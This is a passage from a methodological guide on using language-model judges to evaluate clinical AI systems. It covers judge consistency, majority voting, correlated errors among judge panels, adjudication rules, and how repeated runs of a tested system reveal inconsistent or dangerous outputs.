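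Abstention is useful only if the judge abstains on the outputs it would otherwise get wrong. Philipp and colleagues recommend measuring how accuracy changes as a judge declines more cases, but they didn't test a way to make judges abstain at the right times. As a basic check, a hospital can remove the discharge orders and any other record of current medicines from 50 patient files, then ask the judge whether each summary's medication list is correct. The right answer for all 50 is "cannot assess", because any pass or fail would be a guess.

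## Repeating verdicts and combining several judges

When a judge's verdict is a guess, a repeat run on the same output may give a different one. Evaluators can run the same judge several times and take the most common verdict, or use several different models. Both approaches require more model calls, and how much they help depends on whether the verdicts are wrong about the same outputs or different ones.

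### How often a judge changes its verdict

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked three open-weight judges whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarized. Each judge graded every summary three times with the same prompt and settings. Krippendorff's alpha, used here to measure a judge's agreement with itself, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. The judges were less stable when choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, with alphas from 0.27 to 0.56. Even the steadiest judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

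Taking the majority of three verdicts helped a little. On the summaries, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn that switching off a judge's random sampling lowers its accuracy, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points were no larger than the differences between single runs.

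*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated each comparison many more times. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The flip rate is the share of those 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge had eight questions with flip rates above 20%, and the highest rate was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie, and with three possible verdicts the most common one can receive less than half the votes, in this case 44%.

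These rates are probably higher than a hospital would see with pass-or-fail verdicts on summaries. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the flips. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

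There is less evidence from medicine. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had three judges score three sets of diagnoses 30 times each on scales from 1 to 5. OpenAI's o3 varied least, and its patient-safety scores had an average standard deviation of 0.10. The average was 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the list of possible diagnoses, enough to move many scores by a point. Three sets are too few to tell how stable these judges are in general.

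### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of giving the right verdict on a particular summary, and each vote is independent of the others. A majority of three is right if all three votes are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). Together that makes 0.896. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Chance that one vote is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
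|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

If the judge usually gets a summary wrong, more votes make the majority verdict more likely to be wrong. Yagubyan's results on how many votes are enough show only how often fewer votes agree with the majority of 50 votes from the same judge, which can also be wrong. A single vote matched that majority in 86.6% of cases, three votes in about 90% and 11 in about 95%.

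How much repeated verdicts help the hospital depends on why its judge passes 30% of invalid summaries. At one extreme, every invalid summary has a 30% chance of passing each time. A majority vote over three verdicts would then pass 21.6% of them and a vote over five would pass 16.3%, so the number of invalid summaries that pass would fall from 60 to 43 and then to 33. At the other extreme, the judge passes the same 60 summaries every time, perhaps because it never checks for pending test results, and extra votes would not reduce that number.

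The hospital can tell which case is closer to the truth by having the judge grade the calibration set twice. In the first case, the judge would repeat its verdict on only 58% of the invalid summaries (0.3² + 0.7²). In the second, it would repeat its verdict on all of them. A judge that nearly always repeats its verdicts has few random errors for a majority vote to remove.

A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed with each other very closely. Llama, the more consistent judge, was also less accurate, and scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Both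 judges are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a better model might be both consistent and accurate. But the study shows that evaluators have to measure the two separately.

If the hospital wants only the overall rate, it should usually use extra judge calls to grade new summaries. Suppose it can make 3,000 calls and the judge nearly always gives the same verdict when it regrades a summary. Grading 1,000 summaries three times each gives the raw pass rate a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, while grading 3,000 summaries once each gives about 0.8. Repeated votes are more useful when the hospital acts on individual verdicts, for example by sending failed summaries back for correction.

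Voting also changes the judge's error rates. If all the example judge's errors were random, a majority vote of three verdicts would raise its sensitivity from 90% to 97.2% and its specificity from 70% to 78.4%, and the raw pass rate would move from 78% to 82%. The hospital therefore has to grade the calibration set with the same number of votes it uses for everything else.

### Why nine judges may count as two

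Asking one judge repeatedly can't show whether other judges interpret the rubric differently. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration. When GPT-4o Mini graded the same outputs ten times, its scores varied slightly. The differences between GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 were two to four times as large. GPT-4o Mini tended to call an answer unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference.

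Such differences are a reason to use a panel of judges. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if voters are each right more than half the time and make their errors independently, the probability that their majority is right approaches certainty as more voters are added. Nine independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 98% of the time.

Language models' errors are unlikely to be independent, since the models learn from much of the same text. The correlation between two judges' errors, written φ (phi), is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong about exactly the same outputs. The example judge is wrong about 140 of 1,000 summaries. If a second judge made as many errors, both would be wrong about the same 20 or so summaries if φ were 0, but about 67 if φ were 0.39.

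Correlation reduces the value of averaging. If k judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k times that of one judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This equals k when φ is 0, and it equals 1 when φ is 1. As k grows, it approaches 1/φ, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges would count as more than two independent ones.

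Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were not clinical. In the main one, judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391:

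9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel's majority was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, against 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates, allowing for some pairs to be harder than others, and their majority was correct about 94% of the time. On two similar tasks, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other.

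Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation averaged 0.389 between judges from different companies and about 0.44 between judges from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, perhaps because the judges made the same mistakes in their reasoning.

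Many of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, and several judges could sensibly prefer the same less popular label. This probably explains some of the correlation. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes. By a similar calculation, ten people's labels on the full set counted as about 5.8.

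Much larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three kinds of task and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the spread of the judges' answers with the spread of people's answers, which gives a panel credit for reflecting disagreement among people. By that measure, the 32 models reproduced human opinion about as accurately as two to four randomly chosen people would.

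Li and colleagues found that the most accurate judges don't make the best panel, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When one or two of the five or seven most accurate judges were replaced with weaker but less similar models, the best replacements made the panel 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Li and colleagues searched thousands of combinations and measured the gain on the same items they used for the search, so part of it may be luck. A hospital could try the same approach, but it should test the chosen panel on summaries that weren't used to choose it.

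### Better than the average judge, or better than the best?

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Cohere, makes the best-known argument for panels. Its panel, PoLL, had three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They judged whether answers to general-knowledge questions matched a reference answer. On all three sets of questions, the panel's majority verdict agreed better with human graders than GPT-4 did, at about an eighth to a seventh of the cost.

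GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task because it used outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73 on one set of questions, still below the 0.76 that PoLL reached on the same set. Stronger evidence for the panel is that its error varied less across the tested systems, which helps when ranking them. On one dataset, the gap between judged and human-graded accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 across systems for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

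In medicine, the usual citation is *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of 35 tests of medical language models. Three models scored the open-ended answers, and their average score had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43. Bedi and colleagues conclude that this jury of models reflects clinicians' judgement well enough to stand in for them.

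That conclusion is too strong. The comparison used only 56 outputs, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69. Results also differed by type of text. On 25 answers to medical questions, the jury's figure was 0.63 and the clinicians' was 0.52. On 31 clinical notes, which are more like discharge summaries, the jury's was 0.31 and the clinicians' was 0.46. The calculation also did not account for differences in overall strictness between raters. The published comparison is between the jury, clinicians and automatic text-matching measures, so it doesn't show that three judges were better than one.

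The study by Rouillard and colleagues is larger and does report each judge separately. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 South African hospital cases, agreed on their own diagnoses and scored an AI system's diagnoses against those. A jury of three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then scored the same AI diagnoses using the specialists' conclusions as the reference. The jury's score was the average of the three models' scores. The researchers later used this jury to compare ten models in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026).

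The most important result concerns dangerous diagnoses, which the specialists scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for safety. A judge made a severe error if it scored such a diagnosis at least three points higher. The jury did this for 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for a second group of specialists. This suggests that the jury makes severe errors no more often than specialists do, although the second group re-scored only 30 diagnoses, very few of which were dangerous.

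But o3 alone had a severe error rate of 3.2%, lower than the jury's. The percentages imply about 95 dangerous diagnoses, so the two rates differ by a single case, which is little evidence that either is better. Averaging helped little because the judges made the same errors. In eight cases at least one judge made a severe error, and in five of those a majority did.

Some of these errors came from missing information in the judges' prompt. In one case, the specialists thought the treatment was risky because a stroke in a young patient needs different care, but the prompt did not include the patient's age. Adding more judges with the same prompt would not have helped. In another case, the specialists were wrong to mark the diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, because the diagnosis had included it.

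All three judges and the jury were also stricter than the specialists on average. The jury's scores came close to the specialists' only after the researchers adjusted the jury's scores using those of the specialists.

Whether a panel looks worthwhile depends on what it is compared with:

| Study and measure | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, accuracy on sentence pairs | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
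| Verga and colleagues, kappa on Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Verga and colleagues, kappa on TriviaQA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Verga and colleagues, kappa on HotpotQA | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rouillard and colleagues, severe errors (lower is better) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Every panel in the table beats its average member, but none clearly beats its best member, so the studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A hospital without clinicians' labels can't tell which judge is best, but it can use a panel to avoid choosing a bad one. A hospital with labels should compare the panel with the best single judge. The German audit made this comparison and found no clear advantage for its three-judge majority.

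Finding the best judge takes a fair number of labels. With 100 labelled summaries, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the judge with the highest score may be ahead only by chance. The best judge may also differ from task to task. Kohli's best judge was Qwen3-32B on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar set.

### Turning several verdicts into one decision

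A panel also needs an adjudication rule for cases where its members disagree. Suppose the hospital uses three judges that each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. On a random 40% of summaries they act like a single judge and give the same verdict, and on the rest they vote independently. Their errors are then about as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. For the usual 1,000 summaries, of which 800 are valid, the results would be:

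| Rule | Valid summaries failed | Invalid summaries passed | Summaries read by a clinician | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 80 | 60 | 0 | 78.0% |
| The majority decides | 45 | 50 | 0 | 80.5% |
| Any failure rejects | 162 | 27 | 0 | 66.5% |
| A clinician decides split votes | 32 | 27 | 206 | 79.5% |

The final pass rate for the same summaries ranges from 66.5% to 80.5%. As with clinicians' labels, evaluators should choose the rule in advance and report it with the rate.

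A *majority vote* is a sensible default if both kinds of error are about equally harmful. In the example, it reduces total errors from 140 to 95. Most of the improvement comes from valid summaries that no longer fail, while the number of invalid summaries that pass falls only from 60 to 50.

With an *any-failure veto*, one failing verdict is enough to reject a summary. This more than halves the number of invalid summaries that pass, but the panel now rejects a fifth of the valid ones. Each additional judge makes false alarms more likely. The veto suits dangerous errors that a person can check quickly, such as a wrong dose. The hospital could apply it to the rubric's medication item and use a majority vote for the dates. The pass rate under a veto is a poor estimate of θ unless the evaluators correct it.

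Majority voting gives a less accurate judge as much influence as a more accurate one. *Dawid–Skene weighting*, published in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability without clinicians' labels. The method starts with a provisional label for each summary, such as the majority verdict. It uses those labels to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each summary is valid. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

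For a judge with the example's error rates, a pass triples the odds that a summary is valid (0.90 / 0.30), and a fail divides them by seven (0.70 / 0.10). If 80% of summaries are valid, the odds start at 4 to 1. Two passes and a fail change them to 4 × 3 × 3 / 7, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%.

This multiplication is correct only if the judges err independently. If two judges tend to make the same mistakes, the method counts each shared mistake twice and may rate both judges as reliable because they agree. Better weighting can reduce a bad judge's influence, but it can't supply information that none of the judges has. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than a majority vote on two tasks (70.7% against 72.0% and 77.6% against 77.7%), better on one (89.5% against 88.7%) and equally well on the fourth. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct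 labels where Dawid–Skene does not, beat the majority vote by at most 0.2 points.

Judges can also discuss an output before they vote. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* describes ChatEval, a 2023 system in which models with different assigned personas debate a text over several turns, after which the system takes a majority vote or averages their scores. Discussion could help when only one judge has detected a wrong dose and can cite the relevant line in the record. But a persuasive judge can also lead the others to a wrong verdict, and their agreement should then not be counted as several independent verdicts. Evaluators who use discussion should save the verdicts given before it and compare the verdicts from before and after with clinicians' labels, to check whether discussion corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

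*Referring split votes to a clinician* produces the fewest errors in the example, 59, because the clinician is assumed to be right about all 206 disputed summaries. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 34 hours. Another option is to refer outputs on which a single judge has low confidence. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a method by Jung and colleagues that does this in stages, passing an output from a cheap judge to a stronger one when the first isn't confident enough. This costs less than running a full panel on everything, but it misses errors that a judge makes with high confidence.

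Disagreement between judges does help identify doubtful verdicts. In Kohli's main test, the panel was correct on 90.9% of the pairs on which all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the others. However, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, so a hospital that referred every disagreement for review would refer about two-thirds of its outputs. Using a smaller panel or referring only close votes would reduce the work.

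Low scores can also reveal possible mistakes in the diagnoses used as the reference, as they often did in a study by Rouillard and colleagues. Their jury scored AI systems' diagnoses against those of the ward doctors, and the researchers chose many of the cases for specialist review because every AI system had scored badly. The lower the jury's safety score, the more often the specialists disagreed with the ward's diagnosis.

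### What unanimous verdicts hide

Referral can't catch an error that every judge makes. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges. They sometimes chose different wrong labels, but even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. In the missing-information study, a clinical example, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges had passed.

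Correlated errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. In the discharge-summary example, the three judges disagree about 206 summaries and unanimously pass 27 invalid ones. If they had voted independently throughout, they would have disagreed about 342 summaries and unanimously passed only five invalid ones. A hospital that saw fewer disagreements might think its panel was better, even though more invalid summaries were getting through.

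The remedy is to have clinicians read a random sample of the unanimous passes as well as the split votes, without telling them how the judges voted. In the example, 665 summaries pass unanimously and about 4% of them are invalid, so a sample of 100 would contain about four invalid summaries. If the clinicians found none in 100, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or about 20 invalid summaries among the 665.

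## Running the tested system several times

Running the judge several times on one output shows how consistently the judge grades it. Evaluators have to give the tested system the same case several times and grade every output to find out how consistently the system performs. Suppose two systems write discharge summaries and both have a θ of 0.80. The consistent system always writes a valid summary for 80% of patients and never does for the other 20%. The erratic system has an 80% chance of writing a valid summary on every run for every patient. An evaluation with one run per patient gives about 80% for both systems, so it can't distinguish them.

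With five runs per patient, the consistent system produces five valid summaries for 80% of patients, while the erratic system does so for 32.8% (0.8⁵). If the hospital used the consistent system, it could try to identify the patients the system can't handle and have doctors write their summaries, since a new draft would be no better. With the erratic system, any patient's summary could be wrong. A new draft would often be better, but somebody would first have to notice the error.

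### Four ways to combine the runs

| Measure | Meaning for k runs per case | Consistent system, k = 5 | Erratic system, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Share of all runs that are valid | 80% | 80% |
| All-of-k | Share of cases valid on every run | 80% | 32.8% |
| Any-of-k | Share of cases valid on at least one run | 80% | 99.97% |
| Worst-of-k | Lowest of the k scores, averaged over cases | 80% | 32.8% |

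Papers often write all-of-k as pass^k and any-of-k as pass@k, notations that are easy to confuse. All-of-k suits a system that has to work every time. Any-of-k shows what a system could achieve if somebody always picked the valid output. Worst-of-k is for scores, and with pass-or-fail verdicts it equals all-of-k.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems that audit patients' records, also defines verdict agreement as the share of cases on which every run gives the same answer. Agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Subtracting all-of-k from verdict agreement gives the share of cases where this happens. The paper's reliability measures cover only cases with a gradeable answer on every run, which makes a system that sometimes returns nothing look more reliable than it is. The main ranking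 of 16 systems used one run per case, so the ranking can't separate repeated errors from occasional ones.

Evaluators often have more runs than the k they want to report. If a case has m runs and c of them are valid, the unbiased estimate of all-of-k is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only valid ones:

all-of-k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight valid runs out of ten, all-of-5 is 56 / 252, or 22%. The evaluators calculate this for each case and average the results. For any-of-k, they use 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k).

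Raising the observed share of valid runs to the power k overestimates, on average, the chance that k runs will all be valid. Suppose a case has a 50% chance of a valid output and the evaluators run it three times. The true chance of three valid outputs is 12.5%, but this method gives an average estimate of 25%, because its estimate is above zero even when only one or two runs are valid.

In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 physicians' tasks in a realistic record system, running each task three times. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks on average and 28% on all three runs. If every task had the same 46.3% chance of success on each run, the model would have completed about 10% on all three. If each task had either always succeeded or always failed, it would have completed 46%. GPT-5.5 therefore falls between the two invented systems.

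The paper prints the shortcut formula for all-of-k, although the 28% figure matches a direct count of tasks. Its any-of-3 figure of 57.4% can't be a direct count, because counting over 100 tasks gives a whole percentage. That figure matches the corresponding shortcut for any-of-k. If the paper used that shortcut, the published figures imply that GPT-5.5 completed 62 tasks at least once.

The best-known worst-of-k result comes from HealthBench, where OpenAI had models answer each question 16 times. TechRound reports that the worst score could be a third below the average. The best model at the time, o3, averaged 0.60 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, so a one-third drop would put its worst score at 0.40. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used ten answers to each of 60 clinical cases. The worst-of-10 score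 was about a third lower for MedGPT, a specialized medical model, and two-thirds lower for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

These drops aren't comparable, because worst-of-k falls as k rises and also includes the judge's random errors. Even if ten outputs were equally good, the lowest score would be about 1.5 standard deviations of the judge's noise below the average. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports the average of the worst fifth of runs and the share of runs above a threshold, neither of which keeps falling just because evaluators add runs.

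Judge errors distort all-of-k and any-of-k even more than the mean. The example judge passes 90% of valid summaries. If its errors on different drafts are independent, it will pass all five of a patient's valid summaries only 59% of the time. The consistent system's all-of-5 would appear to be 47% instead of 80%, and the erratic system's would appear to be 29% instead of 33%. The consistent system's any-of-5 would appear too high, because the judge would pass at least one of five drafts for 83% of the patients for whom the system never writes a valid summary. Correcting the overall pass rate for judge errors doesn't correct these figures.

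### A medication-review system in the NHS

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a system and its judge each varied on real patients. The system, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, read coded records from Cheshire and Merseyside in England, but not doctors' free-text notes. For each patient, it had to decide whether the medication needed attention, list the problems and propose an intervention. The team chose 300 patients of varying complexity and excluded 23 because of poor data. One experienced clinician reviewed the system's output for the other 277.

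| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Flagged patients who had a problem | 206 of 206 |
| Left patients without a problem unflagged | 59 of 71 |
| Listed all the problems correctly | 121 of 206 |
| Proposed a fully correct intervention for those patients | 71 of 121 |

The yes-or-no decision to flag a patient was right in 95.7% of cases, but the whole output was right for only 130 patients, or 46.9% (95% confidence interval 41.1% to 52.8%). The team deliberately included many patients with risky prescriptions, so the 46.9% isn't an estimate for typical NHS patients.

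Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures, of which only 14% were factual errors, such as inventing the ingredients of a drug. Most of the failures came from ignoring the patient's circumstances or how care works in practice. The system recommended that one patient stop a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet as a duplicate of a 2.5 mg one, although the two together made up the intended 3.75 mg dose. It also recommended that a 76-year-old woman stop amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually. A clinician estimated that, if somebody followed the advice without checking it, about 92% of the failures would cause at most mild harm and one could cause severe harm.

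The team then ran the system ten times per patient and had a language-model judge score the outputs from 0 to 1 against the clinician's findings. On average, a patient's scores had a standard deviation of 0.192 and a gap of 0.55 between the best and worst runs. Only 27 of 190 patients had a standard deviation below 0.1. Variation from the judge itself was much smaller, with an average standard deviation of 0.041.

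Squaring these figures gives variances of 0.037 and 0.0017, so the variance between runs was about 22 times the judge's. Nearly all of the spread therefore came from real differences between the outputs. The judge's reference was imperfect, though, because GPT-OSS 120B had condensed the clinician's feedback into lists of problems and interventions.

A judge isn't always this much steadier than the system. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) used ten measures to grade records of AI agents doing research. On eight measures, scores differed more between two runs of an agent than between two gradings of the same record. On the other two, regrading the same record changed scores at least as much, so noise in the judge's grading could account for all the apparent variation between runs. A hospital should measure both kinds of variation before it attributes a wide spread to the system.

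### Using repeated runs to estimate anchoring

The NHS clinician saw the system's output while reviewing each patient, which could have influenced the review. Normand and colleagues used the repeated runs to estimate this effect, known as anchoring. The clinician saw only one run, and another run could easily have reached a different conclusion. If the clinician had judged each patient independently, other runs should have agreed with those judgements about as often as the displayed run did.

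When the system had flagged a patient once, it did so again in 96.4% of further runs. When it had not flagged a patient, it again raised no problem in only 62.9%. The team applied these rates to the clinician's totals:

206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629 = 198.6 + 44.7 = 243.3

That is 87.8% of the 277 patients, compared with 95.7% agreement for the displayed run. Normand and colleagues call this 7.9-point difference the minimum effect of anchoring. The calculation slightly overstates the expected agreement, because it treats all 71 patients without a problem as initially unflagged, when the system had flagged 12 of them. Allowing for those 12 reduces the expected agreement to about 85% and widens the gap to more than ten points.

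Most of the gap comes from the 59 patients in whom neither the system nor the clinician identified a problem. New runs would flag about 22 of them. If those flags are false alarms, the displayed run avoided them by chance. If some are correct, the clinician may have missed real problems because the displayed output mentioned none. The repeated runs can't settle this, but a second clinician who hadn't seen any output could. Agreement isn't always a sign of undue influence, since the system may have pointed out real problems the clinician would otherwise have overlooked.

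Anchoring affects the repeated-run scores too, because the judge used this clinician's findings as its reference. A new run that correctly found a problem missing from the displayed output would lose points for it.

### The same verdict with different orders

Pass-or-fail verdicts can hide differences between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that look up patients' data and order tests, drugs or referrals. They ran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital record system, five times each with two small open-weight models at two temperatures. They compared the orders themselves for every task on which the agent placed an order in at least one run.

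| Model and temperature | Tasks with an order | Tasks whose orders differed | Average share of run pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 78% |

With Llama at the higher temperature, the agent's orders differed across the five runs on all 43 tasks. On 26 tasks, the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28, the orders differed in clinical content, such as the test, the recorded value or the dose. Yet the benchmark marked all five runs as failures on 22 of the 43 tasks.

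Some differences were technical. The agent sometimes sent an order to an address that the record server would reject, but the benchmark doesn't carry out orders and returned a success message.

These results come from weak agents, which passed only 18% to 31% of runs. No agent passed all five runs of a task while changing the clinical content of its order. The study therefore shows that small models can fail differently each time, but not that capable agents succeed inconsistently. Its method is still useful for better systems, because even drafts that the judge passes may give the same patient different instructions. A hospital could check for this by comparing the medication lists in five drafts.

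The last column of the table is better for comparing studies. Suppose an agent places one order in 90% of runs and a different one in the other 10%. The chance of seeing both orders is 41% with five runs and 65% with ten, although the agent hasn't changed. The chance that two given runs differ is 18% however many runs there are.

### An ordinary average and an erratic model

Larger models can also vary greatly between runs. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of six leading models from late 2025 on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital. Each model answered each case three times, at least a day apart. Two emergency physicians, rather than a language-model judge, scored all 972 answers from 3 to 15 without knowing which model had written each one. An answer counted as dangerous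 if its diagnosis, next steps or treatment scored 2 or less out of 5.

| Model | Average score | Average standard deviation across a case's runs | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.89 | 1.36 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.80 | 1.03–1.13 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.12 | 1.03–1.13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.90 | 2.69 | 7.4% |
| Grok 4 | 12.65 | 1.03–1.13 | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.53 | 1.03–1.13 | 6.8% |

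GPT-5.1's average score was statistically indistinguishable from those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. But its answers varied about twice as much as the next most variable model's, and its scores for one patient were 11 points apart. It also gave dangerous answers most often, though only one more out of 162 than either Grok 4 or DeepSeek V3.1. The average score was still informative, because the two models with the highest averages were also the safest.

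Most of the dangerous answers didn't recur when the same model answered the same case again. In 31 of the 34 combinations of case and model with at least one dangerous answer, the model also gave a safe one. GPT-5.1 gave its 12 dangerous answers on 12 different cases, so running each case once would have revealed only about four of them.

One patient, a 76-year-old man, seemed to be having a stroke but had a tear in his aorta. Blood-thinning treatment can be fatal for someone with such a tear. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each handled his case correctly twice and recommended blood-thinning treatment once. DeepSeek R1 was otherwise one of the steadiest models, so a model whose answers vary little on average can still give inconsistent answers for a particular patient.

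Liu and colleagues attribute 75.2% of the variance in scores to differences between runs, after accounting for the models' different averages. Some of this variance probably comes from the physicians' inconsistency, since their scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.72. Three runs also give little information about any one case, because a model that gives a dangerous answer 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of giving three safe ones.

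### Changing the conditions

All these studies measure *repeatability*, the agreement between runs under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is agreement under different conditions that the evaluators chose in advance, such as several wordings of a prompt. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models, takes these definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, which recommends testing both. A hospital needs reproducibility results if its doctors will phrase their requests differently.

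A system can answer consistently when a question is repeated word for word but less consistently when it is reworded. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, found that two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 answers, or 97.2%. When the evaluators reworded questions, the consistency of ten models ranged from 67% to 93%. The rewording test had only 15 questions, so the exact range is uncertain.

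Shyr and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 518 medical exam questions and 90 real patients with rare diseases. Three models answered each case 100 times with each of five prompts, giving 912,000 answers. Each prompt asked for a different style of reasoning, such as working through a list of possible diagnoses or updating probabilities. The team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were.

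Neither repeatability nor reproducibility tracked diagnostic accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the most similar answers across prompts, which may only reflect a limited range of outputs. The measure could also miss a clinically vital difference, because two long answers can be close in overall meaning and still name different diagnoses. Evaluators should also compare the decisions in the answers and measure accuracy separately.

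### More patients or more runs?

Extra runs cost money that evaluators could spend on extra patients. For n patients, k runs per patient and r verdicts on each output, the variance of the average score is:

variance of the mean = case variance / n + run variance / (n × k) + verdict variance / (n × k × r)

The three terms are the variances contributed by the choice of patients, the run and the verdict. The standard error is the square root of their sum.

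The NHS study supplies a run variance of 0.192² and a verdict variance of 0.041². Suppose the case variance is 0.09, which means that patients' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one verdict per output, the formula gives:

| Patients | Runs per patient | Outputs to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.022 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.018 |
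| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.008 |

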